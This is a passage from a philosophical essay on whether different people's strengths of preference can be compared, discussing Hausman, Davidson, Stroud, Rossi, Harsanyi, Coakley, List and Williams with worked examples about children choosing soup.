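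Hausman could reply that "longed for it" describes Jill's feelings, and that utility, as he understands it, doesn't measure feelings or intensity. That seems consistent, but it doesn't help Davidson. If utility only marks a place in a ranking, the hypothesis that Adam cares ten times as much as Eve isn't about their utilities, and the zero–one rule compares something else. If utility represents preference strength, the hypothesis makes sense, but Hausman's argument for equal tops and bottoms no longer works, because strength is the kind of extra quantity he excluded.

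### Why Hausman didn't want utilitarians to use it

Hausman's rule covers everything a person has ever conceived of, so adding an option to the menu makes no difference if both people had already thought of it. By contrast, the rule that selected a run for Carla and Dev because of a swim neither wanted used the best and worst options available on a particular Saturday.

The score the rule gives a person can change when she thinks of something new. Suppose the worst life Jill can imagine has utility 0 for her, her present life 8 and the best life she can imagine 10. The rule puts her at 0.8. Then she reads a novel and imagines a life with utility 40, and the rule puts her at 0.2. Her life is the same, and so are her choices between the options she had already considered. If we used the rule to measure the strength of her preferences, we would also have to say that reading the novel had made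 all her old preferences a quarter as strong.

Hausman accepted that the zero–one rule makes people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off, and people who are good at imagining misery come out better off. He blamed the theory that well-being is preference satisfaction, since he had argued that anyone who holds that theory must compare people this way. Other critics had objected to the rule on the grounds that two people at the same place in their rankings may not be equally well off. Hausman agreed, and also took this as evidence that well-being doesn't consist in where one is in one's ranking. So he could hold both that the rule correctly compares preference satisfaction and that utilitarians, who want to promote well-being, shouldn't care about the result.

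Considering only informed and rational preferences would answer some of the objections, because extravagant wishes might not count as rational. Hausman thought the results would still be ethically implausible. He also doubted that many people's preferences come close to fitting a bounded cardinal scale.

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, Weintraub (1996) breaks Hausman's argument into three theses: that the zero–one rule is the only way to compare preferences, that the rule is unfair, and that a conception of well-being is untenable if it doesn't permit ethically acceptable comparisons between people. She argues that Hausman fails to establish the first thesis, and that the third, if correct, would also undermine other plausible conceptions of the good.

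Hedonism, the view that well-being consists in pleasure, helps illustrate her worry about the third thesis. A hedonist also has to say how one person's pleasure compares with another's, and a sceptic can suppose that Adam's pleasures are all ten times as intense as Eve's. If trouble with comparisons refutes the preference theory, it may refute hedonism too. Hausman could answer that pleasures at least have intensities to compare, even if we can't measure them, whereas places in a ranking don't. I find that a fairly persuasive defence of the contrast, but it means that the third thesis can't just be about what we can find out.

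Rejecting the first thesis doesn't rescue Davidson either. Gandjour describes another way to line up two people's scales, proposed by the philosopher Richard Bradley, which is to put 0 at something each person is indifferent about, so that anything worse gets a negative number. Suppose one person's utilities run from −1 to 3 and another's from −3 to 1, with 0 as the point of indifference for both. The zero–one rule would put the first person's point of indifference at 0.25 and the second's at 0.75, whereas Bradley's method puts both at 0. With his method we can compare ratios, for example whether each person values one thing twice as much as another. But Gandjour points out that utilitarians need to know how far a gain to one person makes up for a loss to another, and they can't work that out from a shared zero. Interpreters could adopt either convention without understanding what anybody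 does any better.

### Whims and desperate needs

Davidson's best reply, I think, is that an interpreter who ignored strength would misunderstand people badly. Suppose two travellers each ask the parent for water. One has crossed a desert, and the other is curious about how the local water tastes. If the parent recorded only that both prefer water to no water, she would miss most of what there is to understand about them. She must be able to tell a desperate need from a whim, and it is natural to think that someone who can do that has already compared the two travellers.

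The first half of this is true, but the parent would tell the two apart by what they do. The thirsty traveller would trade his coat and his money for a drink, and he would risk injury on the path to a well. The curious one loses interest when she hears that the well is ten minutes away. Each time, the parent compares the desire for water with the same person's desires for money, safety or rest. These comparisons are enough to classify one desire as a desperate need and the other as a whim, and Rossi's neutral interpreter can make them too.

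The second half is harder to dismiss, because once we know that one desire is desperate and the other a whim, it seems perverse to ask which is stronger. Suppose that, on the 0-to-1 scale, getting water rather than going without is worth 0.9 to the thirsty traveller and 0.01 to the curious one. The whim could be the stronger preference only if the distance from worst to best were more than 90 times as great for the curious traveller as for the thirsty one, which hardly anybody would take seriously. But Adam and Eve both go from 0 to 1 when they get their favourite soup, so any difference in the length of their scales would settle whose preference is stronger.

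So the parent's confidence about the travellers is reasonable if she may assume that people's scales don't differ by a factor of 90. This assumption is much weaker than the zero–one rule, and it would be enough for many everyday comparisons. But it is still an assumption about how one person compares with another, and she didn't need it to work out what either traveller wanted or to predict what they would do.

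Davidson might say that we understand some people as caring less about everything, and that this description would make no sense if strength were always relative to a person's other desires. We do describe apathetic people this way. But an apathetic man who stays in bed all day doesn't behave like someone whose desires have all weakened in proportion. If his desire to rest and his dislike of effort had weakened as much as his desire to see his friends, he would get up and see them as often as before. His behaviour suggests that his interest in most things has weakened relative to his reluctance to make an effort, which is again a comparison within one person. If someone's desires really had all weakened in proportion, we couldn't tell from his choices, though he might feel the difference.

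People who compare a need with a whim may not be comparing strengths of preference. Rossi suggests that in many everyday cases we compare how good people's reasons are, or how much it matters that they get what they want, and mistake this for comparing how much they want it. The thirsty traveller has an excellent reason to drink, since he may die if he doesn't, and usually he will also want to drink very much. But a dangerously dehydrated old man may barely want a glass of water, while a collector may be desperate for a stamp. We could infer strength from reasons if better reasons always produced stronger preferences, but Rossi thinks that observation can't justify this link, and that any justification would have to be normative.

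Davidson can still say that interpreters normally presume that people's desires are roughly similar in strength in similar circumstances, and that no choice they observe will force them to stop presuming this. That seems right to me, and Rossi's later defence of a modest version of the argument starts from a similar idea. But this makes comparability only a default presumption, while premise 4 requires that interpreters can't do without it.

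## If interpreters must assume comparability, does it follow that it is real?

Even if Davidson is right that nobody can interpret two people without assuming that the strengths of their preferences are comparable, the assumption could be false. Navigators who steer by the stars calculate as if the stars sat on a sphere turning around the earth, and they get home safely although there is no such sphere. Davidson needs a further argument that what interpreters must assume is true of the people they interpret.

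### Stroud's objection

A transcendental argument starts from something about our own thought or experience that even a sceptic accepts. It then claims that this would be impossible unless something the sceptic doubts were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* discusses an example from P. F. Strawson, whose early books did much to revive such arguments. With a kitchen chair standing in for Strawson's more abstract subject matter, it goes roughly like this:

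1. We take the chair we see in the kitchen this morning to be the chair we saw there last night.
2. We couldn't do this unless chairs went on existing while nobody was looking at them.
3. So chairs go on existing while nobody is looking at them.

In 1968 Barry Stroud objected that arguments like this claim too much in their second step. To think that this morning's chair is the same one as last night's, we need only believe that chairs go on existing when nobody is looking. Stroud said a sceptic can always reply that what we believe "needn't actually be true". He later accepted that we might discover that one way of thinking requires another. But he said that to get from facts about our thinking to facts about chairs, we would have to cross a "bridge of necessity", and he asked how anybody could do that.

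Stroud thought there were two ways to close the gap between how we must think of the world and how it is. One is verificationism, the view that a sentence is meaningful only if we can determine whether it is true. On this view, if "the chair was there all night" is meaningful, we must be able to find out whether it was. The other is idealism, the view that there is no difference between how we must think of the world and how it is. Both views are controversial, and either would answer the sceptic about chairs by itself, which would make Strawson's argument redundant.

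In *Transcendental Arguments*, Stern (2007) finds Stroud's objection less compelling than most philosophers do. Stroud never explains why it should be easier to show that one way of thinking requires another than to show that it requires something of the world. I may know by introspection that I am in pain, but introspection can't show me that one kind of thought is impossible without another. Stern still thinks we should give up the ambitious arguments, which draw conclusions about the world, because they rest on fallible intuitions about what requires what. A sceptic who distrusts eyesight because it is fallible should distrust these intuitions too, and anyone who accepts fallible evidence can rely on eyesight and doesn't need the argument.

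Davidson's argument relies on intuitions about what interpretation requires, and these can be unreliable. Weintraub and Rossi, for example, deny that interpretation requires comparable strengths of preference. But if the argument worked, it would give us something we couldn't easily get in another way, since we can't settle whether Adam wants chowder more than Eve wants tomato soup just by looking at what they choose.

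### Davidson's argument, line by line

The argument begins with the claims that an interpreter must fit other people into her own scheme, that she must presume similar causes lead to similar evaluations, and that in doing so she uses her own values in a way that gives her a basis for comparison. Stroud could accept all three. Even if the parent must presume that missing breakfast has made Adam and Eve want lunch about equally, the children may still want it to very different degrees.

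The claim we are granting, that this basis relates the strengths of people's preferences, is ambiguous. It could mean that the parent must treat the children's preferences as comparable to interpret them, or that the preferences must be comparable for her interpretation to succeed. Davidson's account of interpretation supports only the first reading. If the parent treated the preferences as comparable and they weren't, she would still attribute the same desires to each child and make the same predictions about them, and nothing the children did would reveal her mistake.

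The next step in the argument is that a judge who has related two people's preferences to her own can compare them with each other. This might mean only that she will reach a verdict, as an astrologer can when comparing two people's luck. She can find out whose preference is stronger only if there is a fact about whose is stronger.

Davidson's remaining claim is that the best interpretation is as objectively correct as anything could be. Only this claim connects what an interpreter must assume to what is true of the people she interprets, and his conclusion that comparisons can be objectively correct depends on it.

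Verificationism would be a risky way to defend that line. Davidson would have to say how we could find out whether Adam's preference is stronger than Eve's, and a sceptic will answer with the rescaling argument. So verificationism, which supports common sense about chairs, might imply that the question about Adam and Eve is meaningless. Davidson would do better with something like idealism, restricted to minds.

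### If attitudes depend on interpretation

Rossi describes a reading of Davidson on which being interpretable is part of what it is to have mental states. Money is a useful comparison. If everybody accepts a certain kind of shell as payment, and will go on accepting it, they can't all be wrong in thinking that the shells are money, because being accepted as payment is most of what it takes to be money. But they may all be wrong in believing that a banknote came from the mint, because where it came from doesn't depend on what they believe.

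Davidson had other reasons for thinking that minds depend on interpretation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that nobody could have thoughts if there were no other thinkers, because what a thought is about depends partly on how somebody else connects the thinker's responses with things in the world. So Adam's desire is for chowder, rather than something that usually accompanies it, partly because a well-placed interpreter would understand it that way. If every correct interpretation of the children also treated their preferences as comparable in strength, no further fact about the children could make them incomparable.

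This reply partly escapes the charge of redundancy. Idealism about chairs would answer the sceptic about chairs directly. But even if people's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation attributes to them, Davidson would still need his argument to show that this interpretation includes comparisons of strength.

A problem with this reply is that it rules out differences that no interpreter could detect. On this view, Jevons described no real possibility when he imagined one mind a thousand times more susceptible than another. Some people will accept this. But suppose Carla recovers from a long illness and feels that she wants everything more keenly than she did a month ago, in the same proportions as before. Davidson would have to say either that she is confused or that an interpreter could detect the change from what she says. In the second case, the interpreter would still have to decide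 what Carla means by "more keenly" and how it compares with what Dev means by the same words.

A worse problem arises when two interpretations are equally good. Suppose the parent thinks Adam's preference is five times as strong as Eve's, and the children's grandfather thinks it is twice as strong. They agree about everything either child would choose, and each takes the children to be as much like himself or herself as the evidence allows. If the children's attitudes were independent of interpretation, we could say that at least one adult was mistaken, even if nobody could tell which. Davidson can't say this if nothing beyond good interpretation makes an answer correct. He has to find some way in which one interpretation is better, or admit that there is no fact about whether the ratio is five or two.

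The reply could therefore establish that preferences are comparable and still leave most particular comparisons without an answer. In List's terms, it would make questions that the evidence underdetermines indeterminate. Only comparisons on which all good interpretations agree would have answers, perhaps including the comparison between the thirsty traveller and the curious one. That would be a useful result, but a weaker one than Davidson claimed in his example of the woman with two similar buyers for her house.

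### Why general charity isn't enough

Davidson might try to avoid these costs by appealing more directly to the principle of charity. Interpretation requires that most of the beliefs people share are true, and people share the belief that preferences are comparable in strength. Rossi replies that the principle doesn't guarantee the truth of particular beliefs, or even of particular kinds of belief. It holds only other things being equal, and it allows for cases in which everyone responds to their surroundings in the same way and forms the same false belief. For much of history, most people believed that the sun moved around the earth, and they could still understand each other.

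If most shared beliefs are true, then any one of them is probably true, provided we know nothing else about it. But charity is most plausible for beliefs that people's surroundings prompt, such as the belief that it is raining, because rain is usually what makes people believe it. If Rossi is right that comparability plays no causal role in what people do, then the fact that Adam's disgust is comparable with Eve's mild fondness can't be what makes the parent believe it. Adam's grimace prompts her belief, and he would have grimaced whether or not the two feelings were comparable.

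### Rossi's modest argument

In 2006, Rossi concluded that charity gives people only a "believed reason" to think that preferences are comparable, meaning that they take charity to support their comparisons when it doesn't. He was more optimistic in a 2011 article. There he agrees that Davidson's argument fails as it stands, partly because of Stroud's objection, but he thinks a modest version can show that our comparisons are justified. A modest transcendental argument concludes only that we must believe something, or may justifiably believe it, and leaves open whether it is true.

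His argument relies on what he calls the principle of similarity. As Gandjour explains it, when we interpret other people we believe that they would form the same preferences and other mental states if they were in the same circumstances. Gandjour infers that this includes the strength of their preferences, and Rossi had described the idea in those terms in 2006. We can reconstruct the argument as follows:

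1. To make sense of what other people do, we have to attribute beliefs, desires and preferences to them.
2. We can do this only if we believe that people in the same circumstances would form the same preferences, with the same strength.
3. Whether a belief is justified depends on how well it is supported from the believer's own point of view.
4. A belief has this kind of support if we would have to stop making sense of other people in order to give it up.
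5. So we are justified in believing the principle of similarity, and in believing the comparisons that follow from it and from what we know of people's circumstances.

Suppose Adam and Eve come in after an hour in the snow without gloves. Their parent believes that they both want to warm their hands, and about equally strongly. She can't prove this, but it follows from a principle she uses whenever she interprets anyone, and nothing she has seen counts against it. According to Rossi, that is enough to justify her belief.

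The third step states an internalist account of justification, which holds that whether a belief is justified depends only on things within the believer's perspective, such as her experiences and other beliefs. Rossi's doctoral thesis, *Interpersonal comparisons of utility: The epistemological problem* (2009), bases the argument on a more specific view, coherentism, which says that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the person's other beliefs. Coherentism suits the argument because the principle of similarity is connected with almost everything the parent believes about other people's minds. If she gave up the principle, she would have to give up a large part of those beliefs too.

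The thesis also explains why Rossi turned to this kind of argument. He considered two ways to argue that people are similar, one claiming that similarity best explains the evidence and the other a nativist argument, which appeals to what is innate. He concluded that neither works. He then examined four arguments that preferences could be comparable in strength at all. He thought that some of them may explain what comparability would amount to, but that none shows how we could be justified in making a comparison.

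The modest argument is meant to answer a sceptic who says that we have no justification, even a fallible one, for our comparisons. It doesn't answer someone who demands certainty. Suppose Robbins's visitor claims that members of his caste want things ten times as strongly as members of a lower one. Rossi can agree with Robbins that nobody could prove the visitor wrong, but still say that the visitor owes us a reason, because he too has to presume that people are alike whenever he interprets a member of the lower caste. If he has no reason, we are justified in rejecting his claim.

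Coherentism may also help the visitor, since his belief about the castes may fit well with everything else he believes about religion, ancestry and the proper order of society. Rossi's argument has an advantage over him only if he can't do without the principle of similarity. The second step therefore has to be true, and so far we have only granted it for the sake of argument. Rossi's own neutral interpreter, who takes no view on how the strengths of Adam's preferences compare with Eve's, seems to manage without the principle. If she understands the children as well as the parent does, then believing that preferences have the same strength in the same circumstances isn't indispensable, and even the modest conclusion doesn't follow.

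### Comparisons across different circumstances

Gandjour objects instead that the principle of similarity covers only people in the same circumstances. He thinks an account of comparisons should also let us compare one person's preferences in one situation with another person's in a different situation. He says Rossi's account allows this only on a ratio scale, which, like Bradley's shared zero, doesn't give utilitarians the common unit they need.

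Gandjour doesn't show that the principle has this limitation, and an example suggests that it can do better. Suppose Adam and Eve have both missed breakfast, and the principle justifies the parent in believing that each prefers bread to no lunch equally strongly. On the numbers she has been using, bread is worth 10 more than no lunch to Adam, and chowder is worth 5 more than tomato soup. For Eve, bread is worth 20 more than no lunch, and tomato soup is worth 2 more than chowder. We can compare their preferences between the soups by dividing each by the same child's preference for bread over nothing:

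$$\frac{u_A(\text{chowder})-u_A(\text{tomato})}{u_A(\text{bread})-u_A(\text{nothing})}\div\frac{u_E(\text{tomato})-u_E(\text{chowder})}{u_E(\text{bread})-u_E(\text{nothing})}=\frac{5}{10}\div\frac{2}{20}=5$$

Adam's preference between the soups is five times as strong as Eve's. If we triple all of Adam's numbers, the first fraction becomes 15/30 and the answer stays the same. So one pair of equally strong preferences is enough to give the parent a common unit for comparing any other preferences the children have at the time, including those about situations they aren't in.

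Gandjour also wants an absolute scale, which by his definition has natural units. This is more than a utilitarian needs. A common unit of any size is enough, because doubling everybody's utilities doesn't change which option has the largest total.

His complaint is stronger when circumstances change what people prefer. Before lunch, Adam would give up an hour of play for a slice of bread, and after lunch he wouldn't give up five minutes. Presumably he now wants bread less, but his choices would be the same if he wanted bread as much as ever and wanted to play far more. If Eve hasn't eaten yet, the parent can use the principle of similarity to compare her with Adam as he was before lunch. To compare her with Adam as he is now, the parent also has to compare Adam with his earlier self, and his choices don't fix the unit for that comparison either. So the rescaling problem can arise within one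 person, and the principle doesn't solve it there.

The phrase "the same circumstances" is also unclear. Adam and Eve sit at the same table, looking at the same two cans, and want different soups, so the principle is false if circumstances are just people's surroundings. If circumstances also include people's bodies, tastes and histories, the principle may be true, but no two people are ever in the same circumstances. The parent has to say that the children are alike in whatever affects how much they want to eat, though not in what affects their taste in soup. She can point out that they are close in age and have gone without food equally long. But she can't observe whether one of them wants everything more strongly than the other, so she has to presume that neither does. The same ambiguity lets the visitor accept the principle of similarity and still say that belonging to a different caste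 is a difference in circumstances.

Harsanyi had already defended a similar postulate as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis. Rossi's defence depends instead on internalism, which many philosophers reject.

### Rejecting internalism

Externalists hold that justification depends partly on facts the believer may not know, typically on whether her way of forming beliefs tends to produce true ones. They will think Rossi's argument leaves out what matters most. Someone brought up in a sect may be unable to make sense of her life without believing its prophecies, but that doesn't make the prophecies any more likely to come true.

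A sceptic who takes this view should ask whether people's ways of comparing preferences are reliable. In *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered*, Rossi (2014) examines the philosopher Alvin Goldman's arguments that simulation, or imagining oneself in another person's position, can be reliable for this purpose. He concludes that under certain conditions there may be room for a scientifically acceptable solution. We can check a thermometer's reliability by putting it in boiling water or comparing it with another thermometer. To check the parent's comparisons in the same way, we would need an independent method of finding out whose preference was stronger, and the sceptic doubts that we have one.

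Without such a check, she should suspend judgement. She shouldn't conclude that preferences are incomparable, because a failed argument for comparability isn't evidence against it. She can still compare people's preferences for practical purposes, as long as she doesn't treat the results as discoveries. To do this, she can stipulate a common unit or, as List also suggests, assume a fixed connection between utility and something we can observe.

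The sceptic may find it hard to suspend judgement. If interpreters must believe that preferences are comparable, she believes it too whenever she interprets anybody, so she has to say that preferences are comparable but that she has no good reason to think so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar worry about Stroud's view that certain beliefs are invulnerable but might be false. The sceptic's best reply is that interpreters only have to rely on the assumption, as navigators rely on the sphere of stars without believing in it. If she is right, Davidson's argument doesn't even show that we must believe preferences are comparable.

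## Could feelings or similarity between people settle what choices leave open?

Choices don't give us a common unit for measuring the strength of different people's preferences, and an interpreter can apparently understand two people without one. Some economists and philosophers have tried to supply one by combining choices with either facts about what people feel or the assumption that people are alike beneath their different tastes. Harsanyi relied on this assumption.

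### Imagining being somebody else

An ordinary preference ranks situations for one person. Harsanyi used extended preferences, which rank combinations of a person and a situation, such as being Adam with a bowl of chowder or being Eve with a bowl of tomato soup. When the parent imagines being Adam, she has to take on his tastes too, so it doesn't matter whether she likes clams herself.

Suppose her extended preferences cover lotteries and meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so that a utility function *V* represents them. Since she takes on each child's preferences, *V* must agree with Adam's own utilities when she imagines being him, and with Eve's when she imagines being her, apart from the zero and the unit:

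$$V(x,\text{Adam})=a_A+b_Au_A(x),\qquad V(x,\text{Eve})=a_E+b_Eu_E(x)$$

The children's choices leave *b* open for each of them, but the parent's extended preferences don't. Say she is about to become one of the children, Adam with probability *p* and Eve otherwise, and has to pick the soup first. If she is indifferent between the soups when *p* is 1/6, then

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\,[V(\text{chowder, Adam})-V(\text{tomato, Adam})]=\tfrac{5}{6}\,[V(\text{tomato, Eve})-V(\text{chowder, Eve})]$$

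and Adam's preference is five times as strong as Eve's.

But that figure comes from the parent's imagination. The grandfather, who thinks Adam's preference is only twice as strong, would be indifferent when *p* is 1/3. Harsanyi used his similarity postulate to argue that everyone who did the exercise properly would get the same answer. Rossi states this postulate as the claim that people who are alike in all relevant respects also have equally strong extended preferences. If so, Adam and Eve want different soups because of differences in their bodies and histories, and anyone who allowed for these correctly would agree about how their preferences compare.

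Choice data can't support the postulate, because nobody chooses between being Adam and being Eve, and the choices the children do make would be the same if we tripled Adam's utilities. Rossi thinks adding smiles, grimaces and what people say doesn't help, because an observer still has to assume that people who are outwardly alike have equally strong preferences.

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* raises another objection. The parent may be unable to acquire some of the attributes that affect Adam's welfare without becoming a different person, and then she can't fully put herself in his place. The paper proposes sympathy instead, an attitude of care and concern that she can have for Adam while remaining herself. But sympathy also makes it hard to compare the strength of preferences. If she would rather help Adam, she may think he wants his soup more, or she may just care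 more about him.

According to Rossi, Goldman (1995), in *Simulation and interpersonal utility*, claimed that ordinary people compare preferences by simulation, which is something like Harsanyi's exercise. To simulate Adam, the parent uses her own mind as a model of his. She pretends to have his tastes, pictures the tomato soup and notices how strongly she reacts. Rossi cautiously concluded that simulation is reliable under certain conditions, and one of them surely has to be that Adam's reactions are about as strong as hers. If he wanted everything three times as much as she does, she could imagine his lunch in perfect detail and still underestimate how much he wanted it.

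### When two people behave exactly alike

Harsanyi argued that assuming people are similar is good scientific method. If two people behave alike in every way we can observe, he said, a hidden difference between them is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". Rossi tested this argument with a case in which two people behave identically, down to their expressions, and both give some option 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale. One theory is that they want the option equally, another is that they don't, despite the matching numbers, and the neutral theory includes neither claim. All three explain the behaviour equally well, so the only reason to prefer one would be some other virtue, such as economy.

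Harsanyi's argument works if we have to choose between the first two theories, because the second adds a difference that the evidence gives us no reason to assume. But the third, neutral theory assumes neither a difference nor a sameness. Rossi thinks it is strictly the most economical of the three. He admits that people's intuitions about this may conflict, and says this conflict is enough to prevent economy from being a conclusive reason to believe that strengths are comparable.

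If assuming less were always better, nobody could infer anything beyond the evidence. Before 1959, for example, nobody had seen the far side of the moon, and an astronomer who said it had craters assumed more than one who said nothing. But a space probe could have proved that prediction wrong. Nothing the two people do could disprove the claim that they want the option equally, because none of their behavior depends on it. The case for leaving that claim out of the neutral theory is therefore much stronger than the case for saying nothing about the craters.

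Simplicity can also mean ease of use. Assuming equal strength makes it easier to decide between people, but so would assuming that only Adam's preferences count. Rossi concludes that we value the first assumption because it leads to decisions we consider fair. That is a normative reason for treating people's preferences as comparable, but it doesn't show that they are.

### Coakley's balls of string

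Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, thinks sceptics ask for too much. The sceptics are right that the evidence about individuals doesn't entail a conclusion about the total, but evidence rarely entails a general theory in any subject. Coakley asks only that our beliefs be justified, and a justified belief can still be false.

In Coakley's main example, ten students go into a room one at a time, and each cuts a piece of string from a red ball and another from a blue ball. They report only which of their two pieces is longer. Seven say red and three say blue. Coakley says we are justified in believing that the students took more red string than blue overall. Robert, one of the three who said blue, may have taken more blue string than everyone else's string put together, but we have no reason to think he did.

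He relies on two principles. Unbiasedness is the principle that we should give everybody's information the same weight unless we have a reason not to, and Coherence is the principle that we should base beliefs about a total on beliefs about its parts. With more than two options, these lead to a counting rule. To score an option, we take the number of alternatives each person ranks below it, subtract the number that person ranks above it, and add up the results for everyone. For Carla and Dev, running and walking score 2 each and staying home scores −4, so the rule ranks going out above staying home but doesn't settle whether they should run or walk.

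The scores depend on which alternatives we count. Coakley imagines a king who may take all of a peasant's property, take three-quarters and spend a week digging turnips, or take half. The king likes the first option best and the second least, while the peasant wants to lose as little as possible. Taking everything scores 0 and taking three-quarters scores −2, which Coakley agrees is absurd. He replies that we should count every alternative about which we can get distinct evidence, whether or not it is available to the king. But this brings back Hausman's objection that there is no uniquely correct way to divide up the alternatives.

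Because Coakley is willing to use options that aren't on the menu, he also rejects Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the collective ranking of two options must depend only on how people rate those two. Suppose the parent compares chowder with bread and with tomato soup, and is more confident that chowder is better overall when the alternative is bread. She then learns that everyone likes bread and tomato soup equally, so she should now be equally confident that chowder is better than each. If she treats the news as irrelevant to each comparison with chowder, as the condition requires, her beliefs become incoherent.

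This is a good point about evidence, but the string example has an advantage that preferences lack, because we can measure everyone's string in centimetres. Suppose the parent has no idea which child's preference is stronger, and thinks Adam's is equally likely to be ten times as strong as Eve's or a tenth as strong. If she measures in units of Eve's preference, the expected strength of Adam's is

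$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10)+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1)=5.05$$

If she measures in units of Adam's preference, the expected strength of Eve's is also 5.05. So she can expect either child to care about five times as much as the other, depending on whose unit she uses. Coakley avoids this by assuming that the same piece of information changes the expected totals by the same amount whichever person it is about, which in effect gives people a common unit.

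He could reply that the overall good may be a construct, meaning it is only what we would be justified in believing if we knew everything about how each person's options compare. Then there would be no hidden fact to get wrong, but we also couldn't discover whose preference is stronger, because there would be no fact about it. He could also reply that Unbiasedness may rest on equal moral concern for everybody. That is an attractive reason to count Adam and Eve equally when choosing lunch, but it doesn't make it more likely that they want their soups equally strongly.

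Coakley is more convincing when he argues that our inability to prove comparisons doesn't make them meaningless. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) raises a related objection to the economist Paul Samuelson's strict standard for what is meaningful, which allowed little evidence beyond people's choices. Taken literally, that standard makes it meaningless to ask whether the subject of an experiment has feelings or is only programmed to imitate somebody who does. Most people think this question has an answer, even if no choice could reveal it.

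### List's two ways of breaking the tie

List asks what besides the evidence could select one set of utilities. One way is his stipulation that moving from deprivation, *x*₀, to plenty, *y*₀, is an equal gain for everyone:

$$u_1(y_0)-u_1(x_0)=u_2(y_0)-u_2(x_0)=\dots=u_n(y_0)-u_n(x_0)$$

List allows the two states to differ from person to person, since people may need different things to escape deprivation. If the parent stipulates that having bread rather than no lunch is an equal gain for both children, Adam's preference between the soups is five times as strong as Eve's. The parent got the same result from the principle of similarity, but this time she has simply decided to treat the gains as equal.

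The other way uses an observable sign of how much a switch between two options matters to somebody, such as a change in their expression, heart rate or brain activity. If *gᵢ* is the reading for person *i*, List's assumption is

$$g_i(x,y)=\psi\big(u_i(x)-u_i(y)\big)$$

where *ψ* is an increasing function and is the same for everybody. Suppose Adam's face brightens as much when he gets chowder instead of tomato soup as Eve's does when she gets bread instead of nothing. On the numbers the parent has been using, Eve prefers bread to nothing ten times as strongly as she prefers tomato soup to chowder. So Adam's preference between the soups is ten times as strong as hers.

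The stipulation about bread gave five, while the children's faces give ten. Each method produces a common unit, but the units may differ, and the parent can't tell from the children's choices which method to trust.

The evidence from faces doesn't establish the link between faces and utility either. A sceptic can triple Adam's utilities and suppose that each unit shows only a third as much in his face, and every reading stays the same. List says that a realist will accept the link as a truth about people, perhaps because utility reduces to some physiological state, while a pragmatist will accept it as good method, as Harsanyi did. The sceptic sees "no scientific reason to postulate anything at all", a phrase List takes from Davidson. This is Rossi's neutral theory again, and it causes trouble mainly for the pragmatist. A realist can answer it by saying what makes one person's desire stronger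 than another's, as Williams tries to do.

### Bob and Bob*

Williams assumes that some comparisons of desire are true and asks what could make them true. He first proves that choices alone couldn't. Suppose an interpretation of a person is correct as long as it gives whatever they are disposed to choose the highest expected utility among their options. Suppose also that Ann wants a walk more than Bob does, so that a walk has utility *a* on a correct interpretation of Ann and a lower utility *b* on a correct interpretation of Bob. Now add a number *k* greater than *a* − *b* to all of Bob's utilities. The new interpretation fits the same choices, so it is also correct. But *b* + *k* is greater than *a*, so on this interpretation Bob wants the walk more than Ann does. If this theory of interpretation is right, there is no fact about which of them wants it more.

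Williams says that a similar argument applies to differences, this time multiplying Bob's utilities as we multiplied Carla's. Williams thinks such results show that the theory has left something out, though many economists regard them as a discovery about desire.

Williams describes two people, Bob and Bob*, whom an adequate theory would have to tell apart. He builds up to them with another pair. On Monday, Ann hates walking and hates running a little less, while Ann* loves walking and loves running even more. During the week Ann's mood worsens until she hates almost everything about as much as exercise, and Ann*'s improves until she loves almost everything. By Friday they have the same pattern of preferences, except that Ann* wants each thing more. They would still give different answers if somebody asked whether they enjoy television more than they used to. To remove that clue, Williams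 has Bob and Bob* start out with the desires that Ann and Ann* end up with, and live lives as similar as possible.

Bob and Bob* always make the same choices, but Bob picks the least bad option and Bob* picks the most delightful one. The zero–one rule would imply that they want equally strongly to run, since running falls at the same point between best and worst for each of them. Williams thinks Bob* clearly wants to run more.

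Williams's own earlier theory, from 2020, also got this case wrong. It says that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes them most reasonable, given their evidence and how they are disposed to act. Being reasonable depends on how strong their desires are, as well as on whether they are consistent. Williams slightly prefers granary bread to white, and he says it would be unreasonable to prefer it as strongly as he prefers sitting in a warm room to being tortured to death. So an interpreter can't add to or multiply somebody's utilities at will, because the desires would stop being in proportion to the value of things. If there are facts about how much better some things are than others, this is enough to make the strengths of different people's desires comparable. But Bob and Bob* have had the same sensory experiences and the same results from their choices, so the same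 desires are reasonable for both. The theory therefore implies that Bob wants each thing exactly as much as Bob* does.

### Adding pleasure and displeasure

Williams thinks he missed how differently their lives feel, since Bob's is full of displeasure and Bob*'s is full of pleasure. He now requires an interpretation to make sense of these feelings as well as of what people do. To connect feelings with desires, he uses a norm of rationality which says that the pleasure or displeasure people take in believing something should match, in direction and strength, how much they want it for its own sake.

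The last phrase matters because good news can contain something bad. Williams imagines a monarch who loves a general but loves the kingdom more, and who learns that the general has died to save it. Although the news is welcome overall, the monarch should be sad about the death as well as glad about the kingdom.

The philosopher Adam Pautz suggested that feelings give people reasons to want things. Williams disagrees, because enjoying the suffering of others doesn't give people a reason to want it. His norm requires only that feelings and desires match, and often the feeling should change rather than the desire. For example, someone who wants honest comments on their work but feels hurt by them should try to let the hurt go.

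An interpreter following the norm can credit Bob* with Bob's reasonable desires, but then Bob*'s pleasures are far too great for what he wants. Or she can credit him with desires as strong as his pleasures, but those desires are stronger than is reasonable. Williams gives priority to making a person's attitudes fit together, so the second interpretation is correct, and Bob* does want to run more than Bob does.

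Feelings and desires often fail to match. In an example Williams discusses, Sally devotes much of her life to fighting climate change, but somebody who cuts in line upsets her at least as much. Williams says this is partly because the line-cutter causes more arousal, which is separate from how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. He accepts that any remaining mismatch is a mild form of irrationality.

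This seems right about Sally, because her choices show which of the two matters more to her. But suppose a man's feelings are all half as intense as his desires warrant. His choices can't show this mismatch, since halving the strength of all his desires would leave his choices unchanged. An interpreter who followed Williams would conclude that the man's desires are half as strong as they really are. Williams could insist that nobody has strong desires and faint feelings, but many people would describe a reserved friend that way.

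### Comparing feelings

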